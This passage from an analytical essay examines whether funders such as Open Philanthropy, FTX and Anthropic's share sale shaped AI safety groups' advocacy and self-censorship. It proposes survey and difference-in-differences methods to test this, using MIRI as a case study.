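These corrections are a reason to discount rumors that nobody close to the decision has confirmed. But even a false rumor can cause self-censorship. Anyone who read that AI Safety Camp had lost its grant because of protest, and missed the correction, had a new reason to avoid protests.

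### What Open Philanthropy's staff say

In a public Q&A in 2023, a commenter who worked on AI policy said Open Philanthropy was biased toward inaction and sometimes pressed organizations not to disrupt the status quo. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy wanted good relations with AI companies.

A member of the AI governance team, who had joined that June and was speaking personally, denied that the funder worked to preserve the status quo and said that none of the staff working on AI felt good about it. But the employee added that people, including some who were not grantees, often asked staff what they thought of a planned action, and that staff would tell them if they thought it might be counterproductive.

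Another new employee said that Muehlhauser had repeatedly welcomed disagreement, even before offering them a job. That is useful evidence about working at Open Philanthropy, but a grantee is in a different position from an employee whose manager asks for objections.

The governance employee's admission matters more. Giving an honest opinion when asked is not a threat, and refusing to answer would hardly be better. But the funder warns in its own guidance that grantees sometimes follow a casual suggestion against their better judgment. If they react to criticism the same way, a staff member who meant only to question a plan could end it by saying "we think this might be counterproductive."

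A group censors itself when it hears how a similar plan ended and drops its own without asking the funder. Dropping a plan after the funder has expressed a view is not strictly self-censorship. Researchers should record the two separately, since discussions with a funder leave emails and meeting notes, but self-censorship may leave no record.

### The sample of grantees' criticism

Muehlhauser said that several grantees regularly criticized the leading AI companies. Some readers doubted how common this was, so he later posted a list of examples a colleague had collected. He called it a convenience sample, meaning the colleague had gathered what was easy to find.

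The list contained 29 posts on X from 18 accounts and an article about Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models. It also included notes that several grantees had graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety index and that several had signed an open letter on the right of AI companies' employees to warn the public.

Habryka soon questioned some of the names. Two were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. That left 27 posts from 16 accounts, plus one by another grantee that Muehlhauser offered as a replacement. Habryka also doubted the inclusion of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before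 and might do so again, and Habryka accepted that it had funded ARC in 2022.

Even after the corrections, the sample refutes the claim that criticizing an AI company automatically ends a group's funding. Six of the posts came from Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Coefficient Giving and other funders made new commitments to FAR.AI during 2025.

The sample is much weaker evidence on the disputed points. Most of the examples are posts on personal accounts, whereas Muehlhauser had said that grantees criticized companies in their official communications too. Some of the critics worked for Open Philanthropy and had no grant to lose. The list does not separate criticism of OpenAI from criticism of Anthropic, although Habryka had claimed that only criticizing Anthropic was risky. The criticism listed is of AI companies, while Habryka's main warning was about criticizing Good Ventures.

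No list of published criticism can show how much people withheld. Suppose grantees published 30 criticisms in a year. They might have withheld none, or they might have wanted to publish 120 and withheld three quarters of them. The 30 published criticisms would look the same in both cases. Adding another 30 published criticisms to the list would not help much, because we still wouldn't know how many the grantees had wanted to publish.

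### Asking without exposing anyone

A survey could estimate how common self-censorship is, but people may not answer a direct question honestly. A grantee might reasonably fear that the funder would find out, or be embarrassed about having given in. A list experiment lets people answer without revealing whether they censored themselves.

Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in a university" or "I have moved to a new city for a job", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those four statements and a fifth: "In the past two years, I softened or dropped a public statement because of how a funder might react." A respondent in the second group who answers "three" does not reveal whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

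Because the longer list was assigned at random, the two groups should have about the same average on the four harmless statements. Any difference between their averages is then due to the fifth. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.2 (both numbers are invented), the difference of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% of respondents softened or dropped a statement.

The protection makes the estimate much less precise. If each group has 100 people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.1. The difference between them has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. An estimate of 30% would therefore have a 95% confidence interval of about 28 percentage points on either side, from 2% to 58%. With 200 respondents, we could not tell whether almost nobody in the field censors themselves or most people do.

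Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take about 770 people in each group, or more than 1,500 in all. In 2025, Green-Lowe counted only about 258 researchers and advocates at American organizations that work on AI governance. Even if all of them took part, the margin would be about 24 points. Comparing grantees with others would require four groups, and with 100 people in each, the margin on the difference would be about 39 points.

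Researchers could narrow the margin of error by choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person, so that most people give similar totals. If this halved the standard deviation to 0.5, the interval in the example would shrink to between 16% and 44%. They could also give everyone two different lists, adding the sensitive statement to the first list for half of the respondents and to the second list for the other half. Averaging the two estimates would cut the original margin from 28 points to about 20, if the errors in the two lists were unrelated.

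A randomized response survey may suit a small field better. Each person flips a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 30% of people have softened a statement, about 65% will say "yes", made up of the 50% who got heads and 30% of the other half. Researchers can use the share of "yes" answers to estimate how many people have softened a statement. With 200 respondents the margin is about 13 points, less than half that of the list experiment. But the method works only if people follow the instructions, and some who have never softened a statement may refuse to say "yes" when the coin lands heads.

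A plain anonymous question would be the most precise if everyone answered truthfully. With 200 respondents and a true rate of 30%, its margin of error would be about six points. But if a third of those who had softened a statement denied it, the survey would find about 20%, with an interval from 14% to 26%, which excludes the true rate. Asking both a direct and an indirect question would help show how much people hide, though in a field this small only a large difference between the two results would be detectable.

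List experiments also depend on assumptions. Adding the fifth, sensitive statement must not change how people answer the other four. Few respondents should find all four harmless statements true of them, because answering "five" would then reveal that the sensitive one is true as well.

The wording should also separate funders from other sources of pressure. A second version of the survey could ask whether respondents had softened a statement because of colleagues, friends or forum moderators. If 30% had softened one because of a funder and 50% because of friends, funders would seem to have less influence than friends. The second version would need its own respondents, so in a small field researchers might have to choose between learning how common self-censorship is and learning what causes it.

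Open Philanthropy has asked its grantees for anonymous criticism, but its grantee survey is the wrong place to ask about self-censorship. Grantees who fear the funder may not trust its promise of anonymity, and staff in a program with a dozen grantees might recognize someone from a detail. The survey also goes only to grantees, so it would miss rejected applicants and people who abandoned a plan before applying. An outside researcher could invite all three groups and publish only totals for the field.

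The percentage of people who censored themselves would still not measure how much they gave up, because someone who deleted an adjective would count the same as someone who canceled a national campaign. Researchers could ask volunteers for their drafts and score the demands in each version on the scale described earlier. If a writer replaced a call for a pause with a request for audits, the score would fall from 4 to 3. Coders would also need to check whether an edit removed a demand or only an exaggeration, since people who anticipate a funder's reaction may correct mistakes as well as hide their opinions.

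## Did tactics change when funders changed?

AI safety groups became much more public in the first half of 2023, soon after one of the field's largest donors went bankrupt. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and groups that had lost little or no money also became more outspoken. The next large change in funding, Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024, mostly affected work other than AI safety. A better test may come from Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, because most of the expected giving has not started yet.

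### Money and advocacy on one timeline

If funding drove the field's tactics, funding changes should usually have come before tactical changes, and groups whose funding changed should have changed their tactics more than other groups did.

| Date | Funding | Advocacy and other events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy on November 11, and its charitable fund collapses | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on November 30 |
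| March 2023 | No major change known | OpenAI releases GPT-4; the Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| May 2023 | No major change known | Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI; the Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
| 2024 | Good Ventures leaves several areas and declines some right-of-center AI policy work | MIRI announces its turn to public communication in January; Republicans win the presidency and Congress in November |
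| October 2025 | Good Ventures reopens some of those areas | MIRI is promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public | More than 1,000 people sign the MisAnthropic Statement |

Funding came before two of the three events of spring 2023, but from different sources. The Future of Life Institute received Buterin's cryptocurrency in 2021, two years before the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety received its large grant from Open Philanthropy a few months before the extinction statement. PauseAI was new, so it had no earlier funding that could have changed.

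These groups acted within about ten weeks of one another, although one was largely independent of Open Philanthropy, one had just taken its money and one was a volunteer project. They were more likely responding to something that affected all three at once, probably the release of ChatGPT, than to three separate changes in funding.

### FTX and ChatGPT

FTX's charitable fund started making grants only in February 2022, but it was already a major source of money for AI safety when FTX collapsed. The collapse left some groups short of cash and afraid that the bankruptcy estate would reclaim grants they had spent. It also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had championed, and this gave some groups a new reason to avoid attention.

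Many groups that lost funding when FTX collapsed still hoped for money from Open Philanthropy, so the collapse is not a clean natural experiment in how groups behave once they are free to speak. Suppose a group got 40% of its income from FTX, 40% from Open Philanthropy and 20% from others. If it did not replace the FTX money, Open Philanthropy's share would rise to 67%. If Open Philanthropy had a moderating influence, the channeling hypothesis would predict that this group became more cautious in 2023.

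The field as a whole shifted toward outside tactics instead. That does not refute the prediction, because public interest in AI after ChatGPT could have hidden the effect of losing FTX's funding. If losing FTX cut a group's outside-tactic share by five percentage points and the new public interest raised it by 15, the share would still rise by ten points.

To separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT's release, researchers would have to compare groups that lost money in the collapse with groups that did not, since ChatGPT affected both. Annual accounts cannot separate the two events because they fall in the same year. Even monthly records could not show whether a protest in March was a response to the collapse or to ChatGPT, because a campaign takes months to plan.

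MIRI had little funding to lose in FTX's bankruptcy. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $132,226 from Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried founded before FTX, and nothing from FTX's fund. Yet few groups changed their tactics as much as MIRI did in 2023. A group could therefore become bolder without losing FTX's money, though the loss may still have influenced groups that had relied on it.

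### Comparing changes in affected and unaffected groups

The usual method for this problem is difference-in-differences, which compares how much two sets of groups changed. In an invented example, the outside share rises from 20% to 35% (15 points) among groups that lose a funder and from 30% to 38% (8 points) among the others. The estimated effect of losing the funder is the difference between the two rises, 15 − 8 = 7 points.

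A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 15 points to the loss of funding. Comparing the two sets only afterward would have suggested that losing a funder made groups *less* confrontational, since 35% is below 38%.

The seven-point estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the loss of funding, the affected groups' outside share would have risen by the same eight points as the other groups' share. The two sets of groups can start at different levels, and a shock like ChatGPT doesn't bias the estimate if it moves both equally. But ChatGPT may have moved the affected groups more if they were younger and had fewer research projects to finish, because they could then turn to campaigning faster. If ChatGPT alone would have raised their share by 12 points, for example, losing the funder added only three.

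Nobody can observe what the affected groups would have done with their funding intact, but researchers can at least check whether the two sets were moving in parallel beforehand. If the affected groups had gone from 12% to 16% to 20% over the three previous years, while the others had gone from 28% to 29% to 30%, the affected groups were already gaining three points a year more than the others. Another year of that trend would account for three of the seven points. Even parallel trends before November 2022 would not show that the two sets responded equally to ChatGPT, because nothing like ChatGPT had happened in those years.

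The result also depends on whether trends are assumed to be parallel in percentage points or in proportion. The other groups' share rose from 30% to 38%, a factor of about 1.27. If the affected groups' share would have grown by the same factor, it would have reached about 25%, and the effect of losing the funder would be nearly ten points. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

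With so few groups, the estimate will be imprecise. If each set has ten groups and changes across groups have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. An estimate of seven points would be compatible with a large effect, no effect or a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

Closures like the Center for AI Policy's could also bias the estimate, since the groups that survived may have had other donors all along. Groups that kept their funding may also change tactics because others lost theirs. They might take over a closed group's campaign or see its closure as a warning.

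### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It also decided not to enter new causes by default. It continued to fund AI safety and expected to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy.

The areas it stopped funding included research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. People in the affected fields said they also included work on wild animals and invertebrates. Few groups in these areas were deciding whether to protest against AI companies, so their later conduct is weak evidence of whether funding moderated AI safety groups.

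The more relevant part of the change here is Open Philanthropy's warning that it would be choosier about recommending grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited time and attention. A group that picked public fights could do that even if its grant was small. The channeling hypothesis therefore predicts more caution among all of Open Philanthropy's grantees, including those whose grants continued.

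Habryka told Moskovitz at the time that such caution existed. Moskovitz replied that he trusted Habryka's sense of it over his own. He accepted that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. This is a notable concession from the main donor, but it is not independent evidence of the caution because he was relying on Habryka's account. He also did not mention anyone dropping a protest or public statement.

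It is unclear when the change began. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Habryka dates the demand for "obviously low" reputational risk to between mid-2023 and early 2024, before the announcement. If he is right, a study that treated the announcement as the start would count several months of pressure in the "before" period and underestimate the pressure's effect. A researcher should run the comparison with both dates.

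The limits on right-of-center AI policy work are easier to study because Good Ventures later relaxed them. In October 2025 it became willing to consider, case by case, both a wider range of right-of-center projects and work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy's staff did not expect this to make a large practical difference. Muehlhauser had already argued that there was a shortage of good right-of-center projects, not of money for them, but Habryka disputed this.

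When a policy starts and later ends, researchers can look for an effect at both points. Suppose right-of-center AI policy groups had an outside share of 30% before the restriction, 20% during it and 29% after it, while similar centrist groups stayed near 25% throughout. Few explanations other than the restriction would account for both the fall and the recovery.

However, the 2024 election might be one of them. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress during the restriction, which gave conservative groups much better access to officials. They could have shifted from public campaigns to private briefings for that reason alone. If their share stayed low after October 2025, this access would be the better explanation. If it recovered, the money would look more important, though groups might not trust a rule that Good Ventures applies case by case.

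Funding from other sources was also growing. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, some of it to American policy advocacy, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. A group that Good Ventures declined to fund in 2025 may therefore have lost little funding, though Longview reportedly relies mainly on Coefficient Giving.

### Who paid for MIRI before it changed course

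MIRI changed both its main source of money and its tactics within about four years, and it published a good deal about both. Open Philanthropy first gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and then granted it $3.75 million over three years in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.65 million more in 2019, and a committee set that amount by combining its members' judgments, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

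Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, made in April 2020, was worth $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to raise $1.46 million of the new grant from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later dropped that partnership, and other donors covered his part, according to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

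The grants could not have caused MIRI to move away from mass outreach, because it had already cut back its outreach in 2013, but they could have kept it from returning. MIRI had a good occasion to reconsider in December 2020. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the research project he had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". Some researchers were leaving, and MIRI was looking for a new plan. All the possibilities it listed were kinds of research: hosting a range of approaches, committing to a new approach, or carrying over ideas from the old one.

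Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million that year, more than two thirds of the support MIRI listed. The channeling hypothesis can explain why a public campaign was not among the options, but so can MIRI's view at the time that governments were unlikely to agree to halt AI development, so technical research was the better hope.

Five months later, MIRI no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin. Together the gifts equaled about three years of MIRI's spending. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the investor's gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

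Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI mostly ended with the 2020 grant. Its general grants from 2016 to 2020, plus $150,000 for a retraining program, come to $14.76 million. By April 2026, MIRI credited it with a total of $15.9 million, just over $1 million more.

### Independence or pessimism?

MIRI's tactics changed in 2023. In February Yudkowsky gave a widely heard interview on the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. That May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. By then the strength of MIRI's demands had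 risen to 4, the maximum on the scale described earlier.

MIRI wrote off its main research project 26 months before the podcast interview and became financially independent 21 months before it. Neither change immediately led to a public campaign. ChatGPT had been released less than three months before the interview.

MIRI's own explanation fits these dates well. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it described losing hope in technical solutions and gaining some hope in public opinion, which gave it reason to change its approach. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, which made the time left for research look shorter. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

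The update does not mention funding as a reason. MIRI could have left that reason out, but its later statements suggest that it expected the change to make fundraising harder, or at least less predictable. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it did not know how many funders of its research would support its work on communication and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund than the old one, or so much harder that it would have to cut back drastically. If MIRI had changed its strategy to attract funding, it would probably have waited until it knew whether funders would support the new work.

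Financial independence still made the change easier. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough to operate for just over two years, so it could hire communications staff and write a book before seeking donors' approval. If Open Philanthropy had still been supplying 60% of its budget, MIRI might have changed course anyway, moved more slowly, or consulted its program officer first.

Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new priorities. One argued in the same update that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that persuading companies and scientists would achieve more than appealing to the public. Since both sides worked for the same organization and relied on the same donors, their disagreement must have come largely from different beliefs about what would work.

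Growing pessimism about research and the public's reaction to ChatGPT explain MIRI's change better than independence does. Independence may have been necessary, but MIRI's history cannot show this because MIRI was never pessimistic, encouraged by the public and dependent on Open Philanthropy at the same time. A researcher would need to find groups in that position. If they stayed quiet in 2023 while equally pessimistic groups with large reserves began to campaign, independence would look much more important. MIRI's minutes from 2021 and 2022 could also show whether anyone proposed a public campaign and what objections others raised.

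### Moskovitz's gift to MIRI

By late 2025 MIRI needed money for its new strategy. It launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). Around 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it, bringing the total to 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In early 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million.

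Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI, and it came after MIRI had published a bestselling book against building superintelligence and drafted an international agreement to stop it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he avoids groups with extreme public demands. But it does not show whether he would have paid for the same campaign in 2023, before MIRI had proved it could reach a large audience, or what Coefficient Giving's program officers would have recommended.

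Moskovitz supplied $10 million, or 61%, of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from the fundraiser and these two gifts, close to the 60% of its budget that Open Philanthropy supplied in 2020 and 2021. His gift creates a new test of whether dependence on a single donor makes groups cautious. If it does, MIRI should now become more careful, particularly about Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor.

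MIRI has not softened so far. Soares, now its president, was an early signer of the MisAnthropic Statement that November. But this is a weak test, because MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled and it will not need another gift for some time. It is more likely to soften when the money runs low.

### What Anthropic's share sale will pay for, and when

Anthropic's share sale could bring far more new money into philanthropy than FTX's collapse took out. Most of it will arrive slowly, and only some will go to AI safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the gifts from the company and its employees, excluding the founders' pledges, at about $144 billion at the November 23 closing price.

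| Source | Approximate value | When money could move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | For many employees, spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the sale price | Some from spring 2027, most by November 2027; the pledges are not binding |

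The company matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend grants later. These funds have no payout deadline, so a gift in 2027 may not reach a working charity for years.

Anthropic's early gifts have mostly gone to causes other than AI safety groups. They include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work. The main exception is its $40 million for Public First Action. Employees may prefer other causes too. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that animal welfare and global poverty charities are among those preparing for donations.

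Coefficient Giving's position could change as well. Its chief executive said in a public discussion in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth. Pollard also reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This weakens their private motive to protect the company, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, how much it can grant depends on their value.

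### The test now under way

Some AI safety groups will probably receive money from Anthropic's employees in 2027, and others will receive it later or never. Researchers could compare the early recipients with later recipients that have not yet been funded, because these are likely to resemble the early recipients more closely than groups that never receive the money.

The channeling hypothesis predicts two effects on an early recipient. The group will depend less on Coefficient Giving, so if Coefficient Giving has been restraining it, it should become bolder in general, for example by campaigning in public or calling for a pause. But it will also depend on people whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares, so it should become gentler toward Anthropic. A researcher who counted all public criticism together might find no change because the two effects canceled out.

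The donors' preferences matter too. Some Anthropic employees have already given to election campaigns for AI regulation, and they may reward loud groups. If so, their money could increase outside tactics while still discouraging groups from pursuing one kind of target. Before prospective donors make their first grants, researchers could ask them which tactics they want to support, then use the answers from each group's donors to predict how that group will change.

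In this invented example, the percentages are the share of incidents at each company that groups publicly criticize.

| Groups and company | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early recipients on OpenAI | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Early recipients on Anthropic | 55% | 47% | −8 |
| Groups still waiting, on OpenAI | 58% | 62% | +4 |
| Groups still waiting, on Anthropic | 54% | 57% | +3 |

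Relative to the waiting groups, the early recipients' criticism of OpenAI rose by two points and their criticism of Anthropic fell by 11. The 13-point difference is an estimate of how much more the new money reduced criticism of Anthropic than criticism of OpenAI. The estimate rests on the assumption that, without the money, the gap between criticism of the two companies would have changed by the same amount in both sets of groups.

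That assumption could easily fail, because employees will choose whom to fund and may give first to groups that were already becoming friendlier to Anthropic. Several years of records from before the first gift would show a gradual shift, but not a sudden one that came just before the gift and helped attract it.

The "before" period also has to start early. A blog post predicting a large increase in giving from AI wealth circulated widely in May 2026, according to Pollard, so groups may have begun adjusting their plans long before the shares went on sale. Public statements from 2025 are easy to recover. Private plans, budgets and expectations are not, and people will remember them differently once they know who got the money. Researchers should record at least the following before spring 2027:

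| What to record | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Protests, public campaigns, calls for a halt and criticism of named companies, with dates | To calculate each group's outside share before the money arrives |
| The strongest demand in each major statement, on the scale from 0 to 4 | To detect softer demands from groups that never protested |
| Responses to incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI | To separate general boldness from treatment of one company |
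| Income by original source, reserves, and pending or planned applications | To measure dependence and find groups that already hope for a grant |
| Planned campaigns and hires for 2027 | To see which plans groups later drop |
| Leaders' forecasts about AI and views on which tactics work | To check whether beliefs changed before the money came |
| Friendships, former jobs and advisory roles at the companies | To compare groups with similar ties |

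Researchers should also publish their coding rules and predictions in advance. Otherwise they could describe almost any result as channeling, since bolder groups would fit the prediction about Coefficient Giving and gentler groups would fit the one about Anthropic.

Donor-advised funds will make income hard to trace, because a grant from an Anthropic employee may appear in public records under the name of the company that manages the account. Groups often know who the donor is, and could tell an independent researcher in confidence whether that person holds Anthropic shares. If a group doesn't know who the donor is, the money can hardly make it protective of that person, but it can still make the group less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

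Groups that get no Anthropic money will change too. Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI safety grants and has invited founders to start ambitious new projects through its *Project Tailwind*. If the waiting groups receive more of its money in 2027, those grants could cause part of any difference between them and the early recipients. New groups should have their own category because they have no conduct from before the share sale to compare.

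Changes in share prices might help separate the effect of funding from donors' choice of which groups to fund. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23. A fall like that reduces the value of every planned gift of shares, whatever the recipients' tactics. If groups with more pledged shares changed their conduct after price swings, donors' choice of groups could not fully explain the change. But an AI accident could lower Anthropic's share price and provoke criticism of the company in the same week, and it would then look as if groups had spoken up because they had less money to lose.

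Cryptocurrency prices have less to do with news about AI. MIRI has received more from cryptocurrency holders in boom years, and it noted that falling prices at the end of 2025 may have reduced its donations. Researchers could already use records from the booms and crashes since 2017 to check whether groups with many such donors became bolder after prices rose, compared with groups that had few.
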